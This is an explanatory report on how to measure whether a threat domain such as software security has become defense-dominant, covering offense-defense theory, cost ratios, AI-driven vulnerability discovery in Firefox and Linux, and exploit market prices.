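# How to Measure Whether a Threat Domain Has Become Defense-Dominant

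## What defense dominance means and what a measure must show

A threat domain is a class of attack with its own methods and defenses, such as software intrusion or engineered disease. It is defense-dominant when serious attackers must spend more to succeed than defenders spend to stop them, and when this stays true as both sides improve. The idea comes from the study of war, where political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when it is easier to attack than to defend. It has since spread to computer security and biosecurity. In 2026 AI systems began to find hundreds of flaws in major software, which turned the academic question of whether defenders are winning, and whether a win would last, into a practical one.

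### Terms

Burglary is an everyday example of a threat domain. Burglars force windows and pick locks, householders fit bolts and alarms, and neither set of skills is much use for picking pockets or preventing it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's makers meant to prevent, such as a window latch that doesn't quite catch. An exploit is a working method that uses one or more vulnerabilities, such as sliding a ruler under that latch and lifting it.

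Finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had been more concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and chain those into complete attacks than about its skill at finding flaws.

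A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before the maker has a fix. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, used the term more loosely, for flaws that the browser's own maker found and fixed, whether or not any attacker knew of them. A patch is a repair to the software, and writing one protects nobody until someone installs it. A red team is a group of people or AI systems with permission to attack a defense in order to test it.

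### Where the offense-defense balance comes from

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to stop an attack from succeeding. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory in a 1978 article on why states that want only to be safe still end up arming against each other. He split the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that already exist.

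The answer to the dollar question predicts whether an arms race will die out or speed up. If a state needs only fifty cents of new arms to restore its security after its rival adds a dollar's worth, the rival needs only twenty-five cents to respond, and the race dies out. If the state needs $1.50, each response is larger than the last and the race speeds up.

Twenty years later Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as a single ratio: what the attacker's forces must cost to take territory, divided by what the defender's forces cost. A version for any threat domain would be

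R = (cost of the cheapest attack that succeeds) ÷ (cost of the defense it must beat)

Defenders have the advantage when R is above 1. (Jervis's dollar question concerns the next dollar on each side rather than the totals, which can give a different answer.)

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, used the terms more loosely. "Defense dominant" means only that conquest is very difficult, and "offense dominant" means that attacking is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defending. The two usages can lead to opposite conclusions. An old rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Suppose new weapons cut that to one and a half times. The period is then offense-dominant in Van Evera's sense because attacking has become easier than usual, but Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio still favors defense because the attacker must still outspend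 the defender.

Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to use. Writers had applied it to the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first, which can change independently. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that critics exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance, but Levy's complaint still applies in computer security. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found that the balance could refer to stability, spending, damage, coercion or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords, and concluded that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. Even spending is hard to measure. Lohn cites published cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

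Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) gives the most useful answer for cyber conflict. Slayton argues that the balance is a property of a particular pair of adversaries, not of a technology. It depends on how well each side manages complicated systems and how complicated its goal is. Breaking into a network is a fairly simple goal, but wrecking a machine through the network is much harder, because the attacker must also understand the machine, and a lot of that knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. Slayton also argues that the balance should include what success is worth to each side, minus what it costs.

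Stuxnet, the worm with which the United States and Israel attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, shows why the benefits matter. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, estimated that the attack cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions. R was therefore around 10, and the attack went ahead anyway because both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year. A policy brief by the same author, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimates that the attack only delayed the program by less than three months. The dollar figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, which Slayton made partly to show how uncertain such estimates are. Even so, a high R only makes attacks expensive, and attackers will still go ahead if the prize is large enough.

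In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Jason Healey (2021) considered Stuxnet a poor guide to the rest of the field. Healey distinguished five levels for judging who has the advantage, from a single computer system to all attackers and defenders on the internet, and proposed some indicators for the widest level. Slayton's analysis of pairs of adversaries covers only one of these levels. In December 2021, a single flaw in log4j, a component of much other software, affected hundreds of millions of devices. A study of one attacker against one defender would miss most of what made that flaw dangerous.

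Slayton's point applies even to the claim that a whole threat domain is defense-dominant. The claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attackers, targets and goals. Software could be defense-dominant against criminals who want money but highly vulnerable to an intelligence service that wants one particular file.

### Ahead, gaining and staying ahead

Someone who reports that defense is winning may mean that defenders are ahead now (the ratio R is above 1), that they are gaining (R is rising), or that they will stay ahead whatever tools attackers acquire (R will remain above 1 at every later date). Only the third claim amounts to defense dominance. Evidence for the first two is far easier to collect, so people tend to use it as evidence for the third.

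A hypothetical case shows how they can differ. A program has some flaws that current tools can find. An attacker needs only one, but the search takes longer when fewer remain. If n findable flaws are left, finding one costs $10 million divided by n. Each quarter, the defenders spend $200,000 to find and repair half of the findable flaws. The program also contains about 400 deeper flaws that no current tool can detect. At the start of the fifth quarter, a better tool appears, and both sides get it on the same day.

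| Quarter | Findable flaws | Attacker's cost to find one | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 20 | $500,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | $1,000,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | $2,000,000 | 10 |
| 5 (new tool) | about 400 | $25,000 | 0.125 |
| 6 | about 200 | $50,000 | 0.25 |
| 7 | about 100 | $100,000 | 0.5 |
| 8 | about 50 | $200,000 | 1 |
| 9 | about 25 | $400,000 | 2 |

Throughout the first year, an observer would correctly report that defenders were ahead and that their lead was doubling every quarter. Then the lead disappears in a day, and the defenders need a year to regain it. An observer could not have predicted this loss from the first four rows, because the deep flaws were in the program all along and had no effect on the ratio.

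By the same arithmetic, if the defenders get the new tool a year before the attackers do, only about 25 flaws remain when the attackers catch up. R falls to 2, and the defenders keep their lead. Whether that lead lasts depends on whether an even better tool would find a few hundred more flaws and whether programmers are adding new ones, neither of which the table covers.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which attackers gather around vulnerabilities awaiting repair. The model has a similar sharp threshold. The expected number of exploits stays finite only while the rate at which attackers draw in more attackers is below a ceiling. The slower of two defensive processes, discovery and patching, sets that ceiling, so AI that finds flaws faster raises it only if patching keeps up.

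The Firefox browser's experience in 2026 resembled the fifth row, except that the defenders had the tool early. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes two rounds of AI scanning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148, and an early Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in version 150. The second round led to more than ten times as many fixes as the first, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first round that the browser was nearly clean.

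### Ending a danger or delaying it

Mozilla took the larger number as good news. "The defects are finite," the company wrote, and defenders can now hope to find them all. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because machines missed some bugs that a skilled person could find with months of work, and an attacker could devote those months to a single bug. Once machines can find everything that people can, it says, discovery becomes easy for everyone and the attacker's long-term advantage shrinks. Mozilla does not expect future models to uncover wholly new kinds of flaw, since an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs so far. It cautions, however, that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs could increase as fast as the ability to find them.

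This is a claim to lasting security, meaning protection that holds against future, stronger attackers at a cost defenders can sustain. It may be right about Firefox, but a finite number of bugs can still be large, browsers gain new code with every version, and a jump from 22 to 271 is weak evidence that few bugs remain. Schneier agreed that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

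In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expresses a broader version of this hope. He wants people to speed up technologies that shift the balance toward defense in biology, computing, information and the physical world. The essay imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings already filter their air and most people put on a mask when a pocket tester beeps. The protection in this scenario lasts because nobody has to stay ahead of the attacker.

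Others expect early advanced AI only to buy time, that is, to delay successful attacks without removing the conditions that make them possible. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it gave the model to about 50 partners so that they could repair their software first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued that such a restriction only buys time, since other developers will catch up. An article in War on the Rocks reported that Anthropic expected equivalent capabilities elsewhere within six to 18 months, and called even that estimate optimistic. Counted from the April announcement, that range began in October 2026. The article said that AI might help defenders as much as attackers in the long run, but that probably no amount of investment would close the gap soon.

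*Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the think tank CNAS, argued that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but that their lead might not hold because the strongest models need more and more computing power to run. Defenders may be unable to afford to run them across everything they must protect, while an attacker can still afford to run one against a single target.

The two views lead to different policies. If a period of early access can end a danger, a developer can hold a model back while defenders harden their systems, then release it. If early access can only delay the danger, something else has to be ready when the delay ends. Buterin distinguishes between ending a danger and delaying it. Alongside the defensive program, he discusses a capability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years "to buy more time". The serious mistake is to assume that a delayed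 danger has ended and drop the precautions just before a stronger attacker arrives. That mistake would be harder to undo in biology than in software, and defenders may also start from a worse position in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage there.

### Five tests for a measure

Exploit prices, patching times, red-team results and the other measures can all shift in defenders' favor. These five questions help to judge how strongly such a shift suggests that the domain has become defense-dominant.

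1. Does a rise have one clear meaning? In 2016 nearly 70 percent of breaches took months or more to detect, and by 2020 most took days or less. That looks like better defense. Healey thinks it more likely reflects the spread of ransomware, whose operators announce themselves because they want payment. Definitions cause the same trouble. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend in live contests. When a defense counted only if the service stayed available, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers got in. A looser rule, under which a defender could score by patching a service into uselessness, would have flattered the defense.

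2. Does it cover the weakest targets? Averages and flagship products can improve while the places that attackers prefer stay as they were. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey of 150 industrial operators in which only 15 percent installed patches monthly or more often. Healey makes the related point that a well-run firm may fix its own systems and still depend on hundreds of suppliers and customers who have not.

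3. Does it reflect attackers who adapt? Firefox runs each website in a sealed-off process, so that a bug in the code that draws the page should do little harm. Attackers answered by pairing such bugs with others that break the seal. A test that replays last year's attacks measures last year's attackers, and a burglar who meets a new lock tries the window.

4. Can people improve the number without improving security? A company can shorten its patching time by starting the clock later, or raise its count of repaired flaws by including trivial ones. Silence works as well. Slayton notes that companies and states often have reasons to hide a successful breach, so a fall in reported incidents may be a fall in reporting. The pressure grows once budgets or permission to release a model depend on the figure.

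5. Does it bear on stronger future attackers? Bismarck's short, cheap wars showed that offense had the advantage, and for their time they showed it correctly. European leaders projected the pattern forward. In 1914 most of them expected another quick war, and they got four years of trenches. The error there ran in favor of offense, but a measured lead for defense can go out of date in the same way. To pass, a measure needs to rest on something that better tools cannot change, or at least on a credible estimate of what better tools would find.

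## The cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending

The most direct test for defense dominance is to calculate R, the attacker's total cost divided by the defender's. Figures for these costs are hard to find, but OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* provided an unusually firm one in November 2026. It describes how an AI system found and exploited 948 flaws in the Linux operating system for about $1.2 million. That sum covers only part of an attacker's costs and a smaller part of a defender's.

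### What each side pays for

To break into a network, attackers have to find a flaw, build an exploit that works reliably and deliver it without setting off alarms. They also risk arrest or retaliation. One way to price that risk is to multiply the chance of punishment by what the attacker would pay to avoid it. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of a punishment they would pay $1 million to avoid, the risk adds $20,000 to the cost of the attack.

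Most of the remaining cost of attacking has been labor. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of cyberattacks, since there are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. They cite research that found it took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and they note that well-paid software jobs draw away people who could do this work. AI is now replacing some of that labor. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to build exploits from flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the test with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

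Defenders have to find flaws too. They then write and test a repair, install it on every machine that runs the software, and bear the cost when the repair interrupts or breaks a service.

Only some of these costs recur. An attacker builds an exploit once and may use it many times. An exploit that costs $10,000 to build and works on a thousand victims costs $10 per victim. Defenders find and repair a flaw once for everybody, but each organization has to install the repair itself. For a company with 10,000 servers, fifteen minutes of an $80-an-hour engineer's time on each server comes to $200,000 per round of updates, although one round can include hundreds of repairs. R therefore depends on whether its denominator includes the costs of one company or of everyone who uses the software.

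The ratio can also improve when a defender neglects security. A small firm that spends $500 a year on security and would fall to a $2,000 attack has an R of 4. A bank that spends $10 million and would fall to a $5 million attack has an R of only 0.5, even though attacking it costs 2,500 times as much. To be usable, R has to compare the cost of the attack with the cost of a defense that meets a fixed standard, rather than with what the victim actually spent.

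Many firms buy very little security. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year. Such firms are relying on attackers not bothering with them. Murphy and Stone think this was often reasonable while attacks needed skilled people, but that it will stop working as AI makes each additional attack cheaper.

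### The next dollar

Total costs can be misleading when the decision is whether to spend more. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set two conditions for building the shield against Soviet nuclear missiles that Reagan had proposed two years earlier. The shield had to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that an added unit of defense had to cost less than the extra offense needed to cancel it. If the added defense cost more, the Soviet Union could restore its threat more cheaply than the United States could reduce it, and building the shield would only encourage more missiles.

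The marginal condition is a ratio of its own:

M = (cost of the extra offense that cancels an added unit of defense) ÷ (cost of that unit)

Nitze's criterion is that M must be above 1. This is Jervis's dollar question asked from the defender's side, and M can favor one side while R favors the other. Suppose a country has spent $1 billion on interceptors, and its rival would need $3 billion of missiles to overwhelm them. R is 3, so the defender is well ahead. But if the next interceptor costs $10 million and a $4 million decoy cancels it, M is 0.4, and the defender's lead will shrink with every round of spending.

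M is closer than R to what defense dominance means, because it concerns what happens as both sides add to their forces. But each measurement of M applies only to one level of spending. That may not matter much for missile defense, since the hundredth decoy uses up an interceptor about as well as the first. In software, though, M can change enormously as spending grows.

### Why the balance can change sign

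Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. Older definitions tended to obscure this question. For example, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this implies an attacker would need exactly $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million, and there is no reason to expect the ratio to stay constant.

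Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half of the border is nearly useless, because the attacker can walk around it. If the defender doubles its spending and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany planned its 1940 invasion to take advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the result would have been notably better for the defense if both countries had spent twice as much.

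Their model of zero-days works in a similar way. A system contains N flaws, and attackers and defenders search it separately. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, up to the point where none are left. The defenders repair everything they find, so the attacker keeps only the flaws that the defenders missed. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defenders put in D, and neither exceeds N, then

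expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

The part in parentheses is the chance that the defenders missed any particular flaw. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that defenders missed a given flaw | Zero-days the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 990 | 1% | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

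When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, the defenders have found most of those the attacker finds, and more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws does little to disarm attackers, because when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker has probably not found the same one. Under the model, his argument holds in the top row of the table but not in the bottom rows. It was probably a fair description of software in 2005, when searching was slow and expensive.

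The pattern requires a finite list of targets. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defense would meet their conditions, and it might not, because a rival can always build another missile. They were also cautious about software, calling the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. Better search tools count as more effort for both sides, which could help attackers first. But two automated tools may also find more of the same flaws than two people would, and that overlap helps defenders. They wrote that defense would seem to have a decisive long-run advantage if tools ever let defenders find large majorities of the flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones.

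### What OpenAI's Linux run cost

By late 2026, AI systems could search at a large enough scale to give these questions practical answers. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and its kernel is the core program that controls everything else on the machine. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased cybersecurity model to search the kernel for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it.

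*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the system as a chain of AI agents. Scout agents chose the code most worth auditing, and analyst agents read it for suspicious logic. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. Exploit agents tested whether the confirmed flaws gave full control of a machine with modern protections running. The system also drafted patches for people to review.

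The counts below come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The last column shows the total cost of $1.21 million divided by each count.

| Result | Number | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | $525 |
| Flaws the system reproduced | 1,724 | $703 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,037 |
| Distinct flaws with a working exploit | 948 | $1,279 |

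There were more exploits than distinct flaws because some exploits were variants of each other. About three-quarters of the candidates were real, so the system wasted little on false alarms. The agents also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks.

The $1,279 figure is a poor estimate of the price of an attack. It is slightly inflated by the drafting of patches, which an attacker would skip. But overall it is much too low, because it leaves out the work of getting onto the machine and avoiding detection, as well as the risk of punishment. It also covers only API charges, the fees for using the model, and not the cost of training the model or building the pipeline. In October, no outsider could have rented that model at any price.

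The $1.2 million figure is even less complete as a measure of defensive cost, because it includes none of the work that comes after a bug is found. Human researchers had to review the findings before sending them to the volunteers and company engineers who maintain Linux. The maintainers have to check each report, correct the proposed patch or write a better one, and make sure it breaks nothing else. Then the companies that distribute Linux have to adapt the patch to the older versions their customers use, and the customers have to install it, usually with a restart.

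OpenAI took ten days to complete the run and analyze the results. By then, the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws. Another 43 patches were in preparation and 299 flaws were under public discussion, according to Radar Digital, which adds that these numbers partly reflect the Linux developers' own independent work. Fixing 61 flaws in ten days is fast by normal standards, but discovery was still far ahead of repair. OpenAI has written that the bottleneck for defenders has shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

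*Defense Factory* describes a recent OpenAI campaign to find, confirm and fix flaws across the company, which gives some idea of the labor cost. OpenAI mobilized more than 250 people and treated the work as urgently as a live attack. If a week of full-time work costs $4,000 per person, one week for 250 people would cost $1 million, nearly as much as the entire Linux run.

According to the same page, defenders have two structural advantages: direct access to their own code, and access to frontier models before attackers have anything as good. Only the second applies to Linux, because anybody can download its source code. An attacker with an equally good model could have repeated OpenAI's search. The defenders therefore had only a head start, and its value depends on how many flaws they repair before attackers get such a model.

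### What repairs do to the attacker's cost

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a way to estimate that. Suppose defenders have repaired a share f of the flaws that a searcher with equally good tools would find at random. The searcher pays about $1,280 for each flaw, but a share f of them no longer work. On average it takes 1/(1 − f) finds to get one that does, so

attacker's cost per surviving exploit = $1,280 ÷ (1 − f)

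If 90 percent of the finds are repaired, only one in ten still works, and the cost per working find is $12,800. If 99 percent are repaired, the cost is $128,000. After ten days, the kernel included repairs for 61 of the 948 finds, or about 6 percent, which puts the cost at roughly $1,370.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and defenders also pay $1,280 to find each one. Assume for now that repair and installation are free.

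| Share repaired | Defenders' total | Attacker's cost per surviving exploit | R | M for the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,152,000 | $12,800 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99% | $1,267,200 | $128,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | $1,278,720 | $1,280,000 | 1 | 100 |

Repairing the first 90 percent of the flaws costs the defenders over a million dollars and adds only about $11,500 to the attacker's cost. Going from 90 to 99 percent costs them $115,200 and adds the same amount to the attacker's cost. The last step costs them $11,520 and adds $1,152,000. A defender who applied Nitze's criterion halfway through, with 500 flaws repaired, would have measured an M of 0.004 and might have cancelled a program that was going to pay off. R is still only 0.1 at 99 percent, even though each further repair by then adds far more to the attacker's cost than it costs the defenders.

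The table also shows how much the choice of metric matters. The share repaired can never exceed 100 percent, so progress from 99 to 99.9 percent looks trivial, yet it multiplies the attacker's cost by ten. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in measurements of AI. On a test with a maximum score of 100 percent, cheap and expensive models eventually converge, but the gap between them can persist or grow when the same results are counted in nines of reliability. The paper concludes that the right metric is the one that tracks what people care about. For a defender, that is usually the attacker's cost, if the formula used to calculate it can be trusted.

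The formula is fragile, though, and its weakest assumption is that both sides have equal tools. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the kernel and found 166 exploitable flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. Three months later the cost per flaw had fallen by more than half, even though developers had kept repairing the kernel. Defenders would have to repair about 59 percent of the flaws the October system can find just to return the cost to July's level. A better tool can also find more flaws, like the one that exposed 400 deeper flaws in the earlier example. If the number of findable flaws rose from 1,000 to 10,000, a surviving exploit would cost only about $1,420 after 990 repairs.

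Another assumption is that the attacker searches at random. Real attackers can concentrate on code they think defenders have neglected, where the share of flaws already repaired may be close to zero. But if both sides use the same model in the same way, they may find nearly the same flaws, and a defender who has repaired all of them leaves that attacker almost nothing to exploit. Data on how much different models' findings overlap would greatly improve the estimate. Two groups could collect this data by searching the same program independently and comparing the flaws they find.

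The table also assumes that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. Suppose instead that each $1,280 buys the defenders one random find, which may be a flaw they already know about. Repeats become more common as fewer undiscovered flaws remain. With 1,000 flaws, M then reaches 1 only when 99.9 percent are repaired, rather than about 97 percent, and by then the defenders have spent nearly $9 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe also tested diminishing returns and found that their basic pattern survived. It survives here too, but M reaches 1 so late that a defender might never get there.

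New code weakens a defense most when few flaws remain. Once 99.9 percent of the original thousand flaws have been removed, one is left, and finding it costs an attacker $1.28 million. If programmers then add ten new flaws, the cost of finding one falls to about $117,000. Adding ten flaws to the original thousand would have made almost no difference.

Scarcer flaws take longer to find, but turning one into an exploit costs the same as before. If half of the $1,280 is spent on building the exploit and an attacker can tell from the current code which flaws are gone, the cost when f is 90 percent is about $7,000 rather than $12,800. All of these figures apply only to machines with the repairs installed. For a machine that is behind on its updates, f stays at its value on the day of the last update.

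### What an attack is worth

Slayton argues that the balance should include what success is worth. That is easiest to quantify for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Exploiting one can pay the attacker a known amount immediately, so researchers can estimate the attack's value as well as its cost.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou, 2025) describes an AI system called A1 that writes exploits for smart contracts and tests them on copies of real blockchain data. A1 succeeded on 63 percent of a standard set of contracts with known flaws. The paper estimates that attackers running a system like this at scale would break even when an exploit was worth $6,000, while defenders would break even only at $60,000. Criminals would therefore have a financial reason to search for exploits worth between those amounts, but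 defenders would not.

Attackers and defenders in this comparison pay the same price for the same tool. Their break-even points differ tenfold because the attacker takes everything the exploit yields, while the defender collects a bounty of about a tenth of it. The gap therefore depends mostly on the size of the bounty. If contract owners paid half of the value at risk, the defenders' break-even point would drop to $12,000. An owner who ran the tool on the contract directly, with the full sum to lose, would break even at about the same point as the attacker. This makes the result less discouraging than it first appears, but there is still a real weakness wherever the people who could find a flaw would not be harmed by it.

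The value of a successful attack also varies far more than its cost. A1's exploits were worth $9.33 million in total, and one accounted for $8.59 million of that. *EvoPoC* (2026), which describes another exploit-writing system for blockchain finance, lists the revenue from each exploit and the number of tokens it used (the units of text by which AI companies charge). One exploit used about 136,000 tokens and yielded $2.5 million, while another used 132,000 and yielded almost nothing. The two contracts would look about equally well defended if they were compared only by cost ratio.

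For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth mounting when the prize multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost, including the risk of punishment. If a surviving exploit costs $128,000 and the attack works half the time, the prize has to be above $256,000. That would deter a criminal who hopes to steal $50,000 but not one who expects $5 million. Reusing the exploit on several victims reduces the prize needed from each one.

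Governments may not apply the rule, or may put a very high value on a prize that has no market price. Even with 99.9 percent of the flaws repaired, the exploit in the table would cost $1.28 million, less than one percent of what Slayton estimated the United States and Israel spent on Stuxnet.

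## The price of exploits

OpenAI's bill for the Linux run came from one company and one model. Exploits also trade on a market, where prices should reflect what many skilled people know about how hard a target is to break. In 2015 a broker offered up to $1 million for a way into a fully updated iPhone, and by 2023 another broker was offering $20 million. The increase may mean that phones have become harder to break.

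### Who buys exploits and what they buy

A researcher or a small firm finds a flaw and builds an exploit. A broker checks that it works and sells it to a government agency or to a company that makes spyware for governments. Nobody tells the software's maker, because a fix would make the exploit useless to the buyer. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) reports that two former brokers took commissions of 15 to 17 percent. One paid sellers nothing in advance, part of the money after about two weeks of checks, and the rest over three to six months.

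Buyers need that protection because they generally can't inspect an exploit before they buy it, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) by d'Antoine, who runs a company in this trade.

Ellis blames much of the confusion about prices on people treating four goods as one. The first is the flaw itself, such as a mistake in the code that displays photos on a phone. The second is a working exploit for that flaw, which might let an attacker overwrite part of the phone's memory. The third is a full chain, which joins several exploits so that an attacker can start with a text message and end in control of the phone. The fourth is continuing access to the target's messages and location.

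Software makers pay bug bounties mostly for reports of flaws without working exploits, while brokers' headline offers are for chains of exploits. Many government customers want access and don't care how they get it. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show prices of $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox.

Maintaining access also costs money, because any update to the phone can break an exploit chain. In Ellis's example, maintaining a $7 million chain costs another $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million in the first year.

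### The scarcity argument

If a manufacturer hardens its phones, an attacker needs more flaws per exploit chain and more months of expert work, and fewer people can do that work. Exploits become scarcer, so their price should rise. The exploit broker Zerodium has made this argument itself. When it tripled its iPhone offer to $1.5 million, its founder tied the price to the difficulty of the work (Fortune, 2016). In 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time, and explained that Android's security was improving with every release (Security Affairs). CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) gives that improvement as a possible reason for the higher price.

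These are the main published offers for phone exploits:

| Year | Broker | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 for iPhone, temporarily $1 million |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for iPhone |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million for Android, $2 million for iPhone |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million for either |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million for iPhone, $5 million for Android |
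| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million for iPhone, $5 million for Android |

The two $20 million offers are weaker evidence than they look. According to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the founder of Advanced Security Solutions had previously worked with Operation Zero, a Russian broker, so the second offer may not be an independent estimate of the market.

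Without those two, the series rises from $1 million to $7 million by 2024 and then stops rising. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* and ForkLog both give Crowdfense's top prices for 2026 as unchanged. That could mean that phones have become no harder to attack since 2024, or that nobody has updated the list. In SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*, Operation Zero's chief executive said in 2023 that two competitors, Zerodium and Crowdfense, were probably paying more than their out-of-date lists suggested.

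Attack counts don't show growing scarcity either. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The count covers all kinds of software but includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Phones may well have become harder targets while attackers moved to other products.

### Offers and sales

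People who know the trade don't treat brokers' advertised maximums as actual prices. Ellis describes a broker's list as an upper bound and "never a transaction record". *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, estimates that brokers have paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximums. For a $20 million offer, that would mean a payment of $6 million to $14 million.

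The best-documented sales to Operation Zero were much smaller. Peter Williams, an executive at the US defense contractor Trenchant, stole eight hacking tools from his employer and sold them to the Russian broker between 2022 and 2025. According to court records cited in Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, one contract was for $240,000, another for $2 million and the last for $500,000. The broker promised Williams more than $4 million for the eight tools, of which he collected about $1.3 million.

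The compilation divides $1.3 million by eight and compares the result, about $162,000 per exploit, with the $20 million offer. That comparison is unfair to Operation Zero because the contracts promised an average of at least $500,000 per exploit. The later payments depended on continued support or on the code still working, and the FBI caught Williams before the last contract ended. The goods were also different, since the $20 million was for a full phone exploit chain and the Justice Department describes what Williams stole as exploit components. Prosecutors have never said which products those components targeted.

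A court document calls the $2 million contract "consistent with" Operation Zero's public offer, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. But that offer ranged from $200,000 to $20 million, so almost any serious price would have fit.

Bounties provide firmer figures, because software makers sometimes publish what they have paid. Apple advertises a top award of $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses. By October 2025, its public program had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers in five years, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Google paid about $17 million in 2025. Google's record award, according to ForkLog, is $605,000 for a chain of five Android bugs in 2022.

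Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, pays for exploits that contestants demonstrate on updated products, and the organizers then report the flaws to the products' makers. A contestant usually earns less for a flaw that the maker or another team already knew about. These reduced payments show when a flaw has been found more than once, which is evidence about scarcity that brokers' price lists don't provide. But the organizers set the prizes in advance, so an unclaimed prize may mean either that nobody could break the product or that somebody could but had a better offer.

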